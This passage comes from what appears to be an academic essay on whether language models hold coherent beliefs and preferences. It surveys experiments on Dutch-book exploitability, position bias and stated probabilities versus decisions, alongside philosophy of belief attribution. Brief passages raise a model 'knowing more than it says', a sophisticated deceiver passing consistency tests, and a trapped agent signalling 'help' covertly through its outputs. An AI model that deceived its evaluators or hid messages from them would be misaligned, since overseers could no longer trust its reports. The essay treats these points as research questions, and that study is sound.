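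Recent models do give exploitable answers, though perhaps not for Goldstein's reason. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in various ranges. They calculated the profit someone could guarantee by betting against those probabilities. In one especially incoherent case, a model gave 40% and 38.33% for two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% for both together. The average guaranteed profit ran from 0.2% of the total stake for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2.

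GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way in all five runs. In Goldstein's example, where the most likely price for the Greens bet has a probability of only 0.4, five sampled answers would all agree about 1.5% of the time. The model was therefore nearly certain of answers that were inconsistent with each other. It failed the ideal of semantic coherence, whereas Goldstein's model meets that ideal but still loses money. Telling the model something irrelevant, "I had coffee this morning, by the way," significantly increased its incoherence.

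### When earlier choices stay in view

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt, the guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B fell almost to zero. This fits Goldstein's reply in defense of context agents, which can take their earlier answers into account. For example, a simulated nurse who has already chosen days over evenings and evenings over nights can see that she should choose days over nights.

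But the order of the questions can decide what she prefers. Suppose the model treats the conversation as coming from one of the 100 nurses and rules out rankings that conflict with what she has said. If the researcher first asks about days and evenings, she picks days. Of the 60 nurses who agree, 40 also prefer evenings to nights, so she probably says that next, and days end up first in her ranking. If the researcher starts with nights and days instead, she picks nights. Of the 60 nurses who agree, 40 prefer evenings to days, so she probably picks evenings next, and days end up last. Both conversations are coherent, but it would be odd to say that the simulated nurse wanted day shifts all along in one and disliked them in the other.

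Goldstein compares such an agent to a resolute chooser, who sticks to her earlier choices even when her present preferences favour something else. Someone might choose days over nights only because of what she chose before, and still prefer nights. A money pump couldn't exploit her, but we couldn't infer her preferences from her choices. Goldstein also suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI. By his own argument, this might stop working once the AI could see its earlier trades.

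### An agent hidden inside the model

Goldstein asks us to imagine being trapped inside a language model, able to control only the probabilities of its words. Friends outside would see incoherent bets and couldn't work out what you wanted, though you might arrange for the first letters of the bets to spell "help". You would still have beliefs and desires. Perhaps a model's internal states could likewise be coherent beliefs even though its answers are incoherent.

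Goldstein doubts that the internal states researchers have found guide a model's output the way beliefs and desires guide action. Beliefs cause actions by combining with desires to determine how good each option looks, whereas a model's word probabilities lead straight to its output. Probability also combines differently from value. If the probability that a nurse's favourite shift is days is 0.4 and the probability that it is evenings is 0.2, the probability that it is one or the other is their sum, 0.6. But if she values a day shift at 10 and an evening shift at 6, a shift equally likely to be either is worth their average, 8. Goldstein accepts that a network could in principle calculate values internally and set its word probabilities to match, but he thinks its choices would still be incoherent.

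Goldstein's story doesn't support that last step. If you controlled the probabilities, you could give "days" a probability of 0.99 whenever you wanted days, and your choices would be about as consistent as your preferences. Only the assumptions of uncertainty and semantic coherence rule this out, and he defends both mainly by appealing to training on text.

### What training by reward changes

*We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, a forum post, contrasts language models with AlphaGo, which was trained to win at Go. A language model that learns a game from written records gets the same reward whether the player it imitates wins or loses. This is true of a base model, but developers can also reward a model for winning, solving a problem or writing a program that passes its tests. The model's word probabilities then become a policy, a rule for how often to take each action.

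Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, describe an agent that trades off expected utility against deviation from a default policy, and note that many training methods for language models have this form. Suppose that developers reward the model with 2 points for days, 1 for evenings and 0 for nights, and that β is the weight of the penalty for departing from its original probabilities. The best compromise is

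odds of days over nights = (0.4 / 0.6) × e^((2 − 0) / β)

When β is 1, the odds are about 4.9 to 1, so the model chooses days over nights 83% of the time and the circle disappears. When β is 10, the odds are only 0.81 to 1, so the model still chooses nights more often and the circle remains, because the reward is too weak to outweigh the imitation.

The reward also has to rank the options consistently. If each of the 100 nurses approved the model's answers she agreed with, the majority in each comparison would reward the answer it preferred, and training would strengthen the circle in the majority's preferences. A reward for passing a test or keeping within a budget doesn't have this problem.

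Goldstein says his argument also holds for models trained on human feedback, because they still pick words from a probability distribution. They do, but after such training a probability of 0.83 for "days" no longer estimates the share of nurses who would say it, so the need to predict varied text accurately gives us much less reason to expect uncertainty. His argument remains strong for base models and for models that still mostly imitate, but it doesn't show that a model trained heavily on a consistent reward must make cyclic choices.

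There is some evidence that reward training makes models more consistent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that when Chandak and others rewarded a model for forecasts that matched what happened, its forecasts became less exploitable, even though the reward didn't mention consistency. But other kinds of further training may not help. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of the now old Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and found that their preferences were generally transitive, meaning that if they preferred A to B and B to C, they also preferred A to C. The exceptions were all chat or instruction-tuned versions.

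According to *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), training a model only on decisions improved its actions without a corresponding improvement in its beliefs, which suggests that it may have learned a shortcut. A hospital might be satisfied with such a model until the hospital changed how much weight it gave to missed diagnoses. The right decisions would then change, and a model that had learned only the old ones couldn't use its estimate of the risk to work out the new ones.

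### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of heart disease and then doesn't diagnose it. We can't tell whether it acted on its estimate, because we don't know how heavily it weighs a missed diagnosis. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) explains that different combinations of beliefs and aims can justify the same choice.

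A researcher can deal with this by giving the model an aim. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes three instructions that should be equivalent: act if the probability is above a third, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or accept a bet at odds of 2 to 1. Under the second instruction, acting is better when 2p > 1 − p, which is also when p is above a third. If a model's decisions change between these versions while its stated probability stays the same, it isn't consistently combining that probability with the aim. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) assumes less about the aim. It tests whether a model's decisions about contracts fit its stated chances of success and some utility function that rises with profit.

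*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin and colleagues, ICLR 2026) made no assumption about what the model values. The study gave cases from four areas of medicine to DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, the last with both high and minimal reasoning. In one conversation, each model stated the probability that the patient had a condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

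If a model's stated probability reflects all its information relevant to the decision, also knowing its decision should not help us predict who is ill. Suppose it gives two groups of patients a 30% probability of illness but diagnoses only one group, and those patients turn out to be ill more often. Its decisions then reflect information that the 30% left out. All 16 combinations of model and medical area failed this test, though often by a small margin. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

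Yamin and colleagues say that an agent that fails in this way must "know more than they say". Another possible explanation is that the model judges each patient afresh in every conversation, with some random error. Two judgements would usually contain more information than one, so the decision would improve the prediction even if the model stated its best estimate each time. On Goldstein's account of context agents, the agent that stated the probability isn't the one that made the decision.

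The study also tested whether choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly didn't in one, Llama's decisions about children with fever. In the cases where a model passed both tests, it would be indistinguishable from some nearly rational agent that believed what the model said. Passing would not prove that the model had beliefs or aims, and a sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

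### How stable a model's preferences are

Economists can test whether someone's preferences are consistent without knowing what she likes. Suppose a shopper has $10 a week for tea and coffee. In the first week tea costs $1 and coffee $2, and she buys two teas and four coffees. In the second week the prices are reversed, and she buys four teas and two coffees. Each week she spends all $10 on one basket when she could have bought the other week's basket for $8. So her choices in the first week suggest that she prefers the first basket, and her choices in the second week suggest that she prefers the second. Economists score such choices by how far they have to shrink the budgets before the contradiction disappears, and hers score 0.8 out of 1.

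Chen and others (2023) gave GPT-3.5 choices like these about risk, time, sharing and food. According to Andrews, its average score was above 0.997 in each area, higher than people's in comparable experiments. This is striking for a model that is now very old, but the test was fairly easy because it used only two goods at a time and a limited number of budgets.

Personas seem to reduce this consistency. Andrews describes a study by Wen (2025) in which roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made a model's choices substantially less consistent. One possible reason, as with the nurses, is that a prompt that says only "economist" fits many economists with different tastes, and the model may simulate different ones for different questions. Andrews recommends testing consistency within one role at a time. For simulated people, the role also has to be specific enough to pick out one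 set of preferences.

Mazeika and others (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of descriptions of many kinds of outcomes. They found that the larger the model, the better its choices fitted a single utility function, as though it had values of its own. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting such a function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. They argue that a model that really prefers one outcome to another should usually still prefer it when that outcome has more of what makes it attractive.

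They therefore took 100 of the statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it chose each version at least as often as any less attractive one.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
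| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but the largest was not the most coherent. The test is strict, since even a fall from 50% to 48% between two versions counts as a failure. But a model that always chose whichever statement came first would still pass, because it would choose every version half the time, so the test is also lenient. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models develop coherent values just by getting larger.

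The way a researcher asks can also change which option a model appears to prefer. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, another forum post, describes a pattern that psychologists have long known in people. Someone might choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet demand more money to sell the second gamble. The post suggests that choosing draws attention to the probability, while setting a price draws attention to the prize. It also considers that a model may switch between several ways of responding, each of them coherent, like a model that answers as a different nurse each time. Its experiment can't separate these explanations. A researcher who wants to know which gamble simulated customers prefer should at least ask for both a choice and a price.

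### Plans that last

None of these experiments tests intentions, because they all measure separate choices and not whether the model carries out a plan. An intention has to last until it is time to act. A person should give it up for good reasons, but not because of a passing temptation. The nurse who intends to become a midwife shouldn't reconsider every time she has a bad day, but she should if the course closes.

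Agents that work on long tasks, such as coding agents, offer a better test. We need to see whether the agent takes the steps its goal requires and drops those that no longer work. Persistence alone is not enough, because an agent can persist with a failing strategy, as Claude Opus 5 did in Xiao and Yu's search tasks.

A language model's plan may last only because it is written down. Suppose a simulated nurse writes "I'll apply by June" and the researcher later deletes that sentence. If she then forgets to apply, the plan depended on the text. It could still count as an intention, since people rely on diaries too. But the researcher could also insert "I've decided to become a pilot", and the model might continue as if she had made that decision. A person who found the same words in her diary would probably remember that she hadn't.

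This affects how researchers should simulate behaviour over time. Suppose an economist wants to know how many people who intend to save actually do so, and simulates each month in a new conversation. Simulated people who fail to save may be weak-willed, as many real people are. But if the March prompt leaves out what they decided in January, they have no January decision to go back on.

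## When a failure is irrationality and when the standard does not apply

A simulated saver can't be weak-willed if she has no earlier decision to go back on. Some philosophers make a broader claim, that nothing has beliefs unless it is at least fairly rational. On this view, if a system's answers are incoherent enough, we should conclude that it has no beliefs rather than bad ones. A mediocre score on a rationality test might therefore show that a system reasons badly, while a very low score might show that it doesn't reason at all and is arational rather than irrational.

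### Rationality as a condition of belief

Donald Davidson defended this view in the 1970s by considering how an interpreter could understand a speaker whose language he doesn't know. What she says depends both on what she believes and on what her words mean, and the interpreter knows neither. To begin, he has to assume that her beliefs are mostly true and consistent by his own standards. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.

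In one of Davidson's examples, a man sees a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ mainly in where the rear mast stands. If the man has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch, though he may have confused the two boats. Davidson thought that if no interpretation made a creature's beliefs largely true and consistent, we would have no reason to think it believed or said anything. On this view, a creature can still be irrational as long as it is mostly rational. Rosa, the simulated astrologer, has to be right about a lot to do with planets and careers before we can tell what she is wrong about.

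It is almost too easy to interpret a language model charitably, because it learned from text that people wrote, and so nearly every sentence it produces makes sense by itself. It is harder to find a single set of beliefs behind many of its sentences, or behind its sentences and its actions.

In 1971, Daniel Dennett pointed out that we can predict a chess computer's next move from physics, from its program, or by assuming that it wants to win and will choose the best move it can. He called treating the computer as a rational player in this way taking the "intentional stance". In his view, a system has beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour. When the strategy fails, we predict the behaviour from how the system is built instead.

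Dennett also discussed a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents, takes a quarter, and gives back a dime and a penny, which is two cents too little. Perhaps he thinks that 25 minus 12 is 11, or misjudged the coins, and there may be no exact belief that explains the slip. But if he apologises and hands over two more cents when the customer complains, his behaviour as a whole makes sense only if he has beliefs about money. We can explain a language model's slips in the same way if enough of its other behaviour makes sense.

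In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak required only that a believer make some of the obvious inferences from its beliefs and remove some of the inconsistencies. Perfect consistency is too demanding a standard, because checking even 138 independent statements with a truth table takes 2¹³⁸ rows, about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the universe has existed.

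"Some" is vague, but a single conversation with a recent model seems to meet the requirement. Filbry and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely broke the rules of probability when it could see its earlier answers. The case for the network is weaker, since nothing it does in one conversation removes a conflict with another conversation.

### An argument that language models don't think

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, use the link between thinking and rationality to argue that ChatGPT has no thoughts at all. The argument is short:

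1. If a language model thinks, it is rational.
2. If a language model thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore, a language model does not think.

Both premises can be true if the model doesn't think, even though they look contradictory. Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if it responds correctly to its evidence. Gottlieb and colleagues explain that this requires the thinker's premises to entail or support its conclusions in most cases. The second premise of the argument rests on Stoljar and Zhang's view that a model's own premises would be about which tokens tend to follow which. A model that inferred "the test is reliable" from "the word 'reliable' often follows 'the test is'" would be confusing words with things, and it would make this mistake every time it drew a conclusion about the world.

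That premise is doubtful even if models start from facts about tokens. Most people who call a test reliable have some reason to, so the frequency of the phrase is weak evidence that the test is reliable. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that the model would also need to believe that writers are mostly right. But experiments on Othello-GPT suggest that training on text can produce states that track both the board and the list of moves, and a model with such states wouldn't have to reason from tokens alone.

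Gottlieb and colleagues argue against the first premise instead. Stoljar and Zhang defend it by imagining a thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence, and they say it would be better not to call this a thinker. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that anything irrational is making incorrect inferences, which are still inferences, and that making inferences is thinking. A pupil who makes a bad inference in their homework has still made an inference, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees the stick.

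They check the reply against three theories of inference, one of which applies even to lions. On that theory, a lioness who has learned that giraffes can't kick when stuck in a sandy riverbed makes an inference when she attacks one there. She has still made an inference if the sand is slightly too shallow and the giraffe kicks her.

These examples all involve creatures that usually get things right. The pupil has done plenty of sums correctly, and the lioness has caught giraffes before. Suppose instead that everything a pupil wrote was like "the test is reliable, so it is Tuesday, so 17". The teacher would have trouble finding any inferences to mark wrong, which was Davidson's point. So Gottlieb and colleagues are right that an irrational model would be a thinker, but they haven't shown that a completely incoherent one would count as irrational. The models in recent experiments are far more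 coherent than that.

### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association and are therefore arational rather than irrational. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and vomits. The smell may make her feel sick for years, even after she learns that somebody had poisoned the fish. Information doesn't break the association, but it fades if she keeps meeting the smell without getting ill (extinction) or if the smell becomes paired with something pleasant (counterconditioning). Gottlieb and colleagues infer that a link between thoughts is probably associative if these are the only direct ways to change it.

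The paper then discusses ways to change what a model does. Further training on text resembles extinction. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously" until training on enough Wikipedia text weakens the link. Training on human ratings resembles counterconditioning, because low scores discourage an answer the model used to give. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the software samples, doesn't target any particular link.

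If a user points out during a conversation that Baltimore is not in Texas and the model stops calling it the capital of Texas, the model seems to have responded to a reason, but Gottlieb and colleagues deny that it has. They argue that a thinker can act for a reason only if it believes that reason, and that a model's beliefs would have to be stored in its parameters, which stay the same throughout the conversation.

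This step is the weakest because, as with updating on evidence, it counts only against the network, not against a persona or a context agent. A man with severe amnesia can be persuaded of something at lunch even if he forgets it by dinner. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, along with lasting beliefs. They also grant that a model can work out a rule such as y = 2x + 1 from three examples in a prompt, which doesn't look much like associative learning.

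Their warning about parts and wholes is more persuasive. Seeing requires inference, because the light reaching the eye could have come from many different scenes, but a person's early visual system makes these inferences and she doesn't. A language model could likewise do something that requires inference even though only a component of it infers. The same caution applies to errors. Two equal lines can look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. The error is in her visual system, and she is irrational only if she still believes the lines are unequal. So a researcher who finds a distortion in one part of a network also needs to know whether it affects the model's conclusions when the model has the means to correct it.

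### Whether experiments can show people to be irrational

Philosophers argued about the same distinction when psychologists such as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began to report systematic errors in human reasoning. In 1981, L. Jonathan Cohen claimed that no experiment could show people to be irrational. He thought that standards of good reasoning come from ordinary people's considered intuitions, much as a grammar of English comes from native speakers' sense of which sentences sound right. He argued that the same intuitions also reveal people's underlying competence, so that competence can't fall short of the standard. Cohen attributed wrong answers to illusions, lack of education, or experimenters who had applied the wrong standard or misapplied the right one.

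One of his examples is close to the nurse's problem. A patient has either disease A or disease B, and A is 19 times as common. A test that is right for 80% of patients with either disease says that he has B. By Bayes' theorem, he probably has A:

P(A | test says B) = (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 0.83

Cohen thought that the patient should still choose the treatment for B, because he can infer little about his own case from how common A is among people in general. This is hard to accept if the hospital has many such patients. Of every 100 patients, 23 would get a result of B, and 19 of those would have A and get the wrong treatment.

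Stephen Stich replied that people's considered intuitions can be bad. Even after reflection, some people think a coin is more likely to land heads after a long run of tails. If considered intuitions set the standard, this fallacy would be good reasoning for them, so Stich rejected Cohen's account. The accuracy argument for coherent credences provides a standard that doesn't depend on what seems right to anyone. By that kind of standard, people's competence can itself be faulty, and experiments can provide evidence that it is.

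The dispute extends to conspiracy theories and delusions. In *Irrationality*, Sullivan-Bissett considers whether some of them might be appropriate responses to the evidence people have.

Stich also doubted that belief requires rationality. He suggested that we most readily attribute beliefs to creatures that think as we do, including those that make the same mistakes. If he is right, it may be easier to attribute beliefs to a simulated nurse who answers 80% than to one who always applies Bayes' theorem, because the first nurse's mistakes are familiar.

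### Whether a model has a competence to fall short of

An error is a lapse in performance only if it departs from an underlying competence. Gottlieb and colleagues discuss a theory by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum in which a mind has a built-in rule of inference if it would always follow the rule when nothing interfered, even if the rule describes only a small share of what the mind does. A low score therefore can't disprove competence, but this defence works for almost any score, so it needs independent support.

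Researchers can look for evidence of interference by removing its possible sources. In the protein task described earlier, Gemma 4 31B updated accurately only when it could reason step by step. A pupil who does arithmetic badly in her head but well on paper shows the same pattern, and we would say she can do arithmetic. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to run code to solve the harder version. That resembles a pupil using a calculator, whose correct answers are weaker evidence of her own ability, although Gemini wrote the program itself.

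Goldstein is doubtful because a model's word probabilities lead directly to its output, so its circular choices would be part of how it normally works rather than lapses.

*We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* adds that nothing in training on text directly promotes rational behaviour. When a model is rational, it is emulating rationality found in its training text, and it may switch to emulating something else. On this account, a model's basic competence is imitation, and an answer of 80% in the nurse's voice could be an exercise of that competence.

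The account fits base models better than models that developers have rewarded for correct answers. It also predicts that a model will reason well mainly where the text resembles what careful reasoners write. Avena and colleagues found that their models did worse on disguised paradoxes, which fits this prediction, but a person who had memorised the paradoxes would do worse on them too.

### Interpreting unfamiliar people

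Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare the puzzle of impressive models that behave strangely with one that social scientists have long faced when studying other cultures. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described a classic case in 1937. Among the Azande of central Africa, old granaries sometimes collapsed on people sitting in their shade, and the Azande blamed witchcraft. They knew that termites had eaten the supports, but they used witchcraft to explain why a granary fell just when those particular people were under it.

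A harder case is his observation that the Azande believed sons inherit witchcraft from their fathers. This seems to imply that if one man is a witch, all the men of his clan are too. The Azande saw the point of this argument but didn't accept the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Winch thought an observer who called this inconsistent would be mistaken, because the Azande used the idea to deal with particular misfortunes and had no interest in a general theory of witchcraft.

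Browning and Theunissen argue that pragmatic, pluralist approaches from the social sciences are useful for understanding language models. These approaches let an interpreter explain some behaviour by reasons and other behaviour by causes that aren't reasons, depending on what she needs to understand. Browning and Theunissen say this helps us see when it is appropriate to regard behaviour as irrational and explain it in non-rational terms.

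But a non-rational explanation doesn't by itself excuse anyone from the standards. A man may have staked his house on a horse because he was drunk, but it was still a foolish bet. The comparison with other cultures is also partly reversed for language models. Evans-Pritchard found familiar reasoning behind claims that were strange to him, whereas a language model's ordinary sentences may come from a very unfamiliar process.

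### An answer that flips when two options swap places

Suppose a researcher asks a simulated doctor to choose between two drugs, P and Q, and he chooses whichever is listed first, as option A. We could say that he is biased towards the first option he reads. He would presumably agree that the order of a list is no reason to prescribe a drug, so he is irrational by his own standards. Or we could say that the model is more likely to output "A" than "B" after a question in this format, in which case his answers may not express a preference between the drugs.

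Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, describe models' choices with a formula that separates an option's position from its merits:

odds of choosing the first option = e^(c + v)

Here v measures how strongly the merits favour the first option, and c measures any tendency to choose the first option regardless of its merits. Suppose c is 1 and the merits favour P by only 0.4. When P comes first, v is 0.4, and the odds of choosing P are e^1.4, or about 4 to 1. When P comes second, v is −0.4, and the odds of choosing Q are e^0.6, or about 1.8 to 1.

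| How strongly the merits favour P | P chosen when first | P chosen when second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80% | 35% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% |

The same tendency reverses the usual choice when the drugs are about equally good but not when P is much better. If most reversals happen between nearly equal drugs, the doctor's preferences are largely intact. A person who picks the first of two nearly equal drugs on a list has done little wrong.

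Freedman and Toni always put option A first, so their formula can't separate the effect of the place in the list from the effect of the letter. A researcher could label the first drug B and see whether the choices follow the letter. She could also tell the model that a coin toss decided the order. If the effect then disappears, the model may have treated the order as information, just as a diner might assume that a restaurant lists its best dish first. That would be a response to reasons, even if a mistaken one. If the effect persists with two identical drugs and every kind of label, text position is a more plausible explanation.

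She should also look at what the doctor does next. If he defends Q to a colleague and prescribes it again when there is no list, he has something like a preference, though he formed it badly.

People have position effects too. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that when shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings, they chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nearly all of them denied that position had influenced them. We still attribute preferences about clothes to these shoppers, because such preferences explain the rest of their shopping. Whether we can do the same for a language model depends on how well beliefs and preferences explain its other answers.

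### Whether attributing beliefs helps to predict answers

In the dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a speaker can't find a word for a model's beliefs that her audience will accept. She points out that people's stated probabilities often break the axioms too, and proposes looking for properties we expect human beliefs to have, such as some correspondence to behaviour. Two other works from 2026 report such tests.

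*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* describes an experiment that tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For every case, each model answered 16 prompts in separate runs. It estimated how likely the claim was in three of them and made a decision, such as whether to test the patient, in the other 13.

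The researchers assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a decision, the formula was

ln(odds of acting) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z))

where α and β depend on the prompt. If α is 1.39 and β is 2, for example, a model acts half the time when z is one third, 80% of the time when z is 0.5, and 5% of the time when z is 0.1. The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

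For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict. The predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate even when the researchers fitted the formula in two areas and tested it in the third, using new wording for the instructions. Using two numbers instead of one to represent the model's state did not detectably improve the predictions.

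A very simple program could also pass. If it calculated each patient's risk of kidney disease and applied every instruction to that figure, the figure would predict its decisions perfectly. Few people would say that the program had beliefs about the patient, and we wouldn't need to, because its code predicts its behaviour just as well. Nobody has a comparably simple description of a large language model, so interpretationists have a better reason to attribute beliefs to one. The researchers acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

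They also tested whether beliefs belong to a model or to a single run of it. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. For a given case, about half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This counts against Gottlieb and colleagues' claim that only a change in parameters could change a model's beliefs, at least if a belief is whatever best predicts behaviour.

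Freedman and Toni tested models' preferences and reasons. The models chose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and patient adherence. The researchers used 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave each attribute, then tested the estimates on 100 new problems. They presented every problem in four versions, three times each, to four models with and without reasoning, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B.

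The weights predicted 80.4% of choices on the new problems, close to the maximum of about 85% for any rule that gives each problem one fixed answer. The maximum is below 100% because two runs of the same problem, which could differ in the order of the options or attributes, led to the same choice only 73.3% of the time. Counting which option was better on more attributes did 17% worse than the estimated weights.

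The models were worse at saying why they had chosen an option. In 61.0% of cases, the attribute they named as most important was the one the weights identified. This is less impressive than it looks, since often only one or two of the four attributes favour the chosen option, which leaves few plausible answers. But the models weren't naming attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

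Freedman and Toni removed attributes from the problems to test which account was better when the two disagreed. In 314 such cases, removing the attribute that the weights identified changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, and removing the one the model had named changed it 36.0% of the time. They conclude that the models have at most "superficial beliefs", meaning local patterns of priorities that guide their choices but which the models can only partly report. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers couldn't report the influence of position either, so poor self-knowledge doesn't show that a standard of rationality doesn't apply.

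Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise the possibility that models have acceptances instead of beliefs. A barrister may accept her client's story during a trial without believing it. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, whereas belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts. Friedman and Duede think researchers have to vary the stakes and the evidence, and observe how a model behaves in many settings.

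The experiment on kidney disease goes some way towards this. Its prompts varied how bad a wrong decision would be, and a single degree of belief still predicted the strongest models' answers. But these consequences existed only in the prompts, and no model had a patient or a reputation to lose.

Researchers could use the same method to test whether a simulated person has beliefs that we can judge. They could ask Rosa 16 differently worded questions about each of several hundred horoscopes, some about how likely a prediction is and others about whether a client should act on it. If a single number for each horoscope predicted her answers, we would have a reason to attribute beliefs to her and to call those beliefs irrational when she ignored the evidence. If her answers to one wording didn't help predict her answers to another, calling her irrational would credit her with beliefs that she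 doesn't have.
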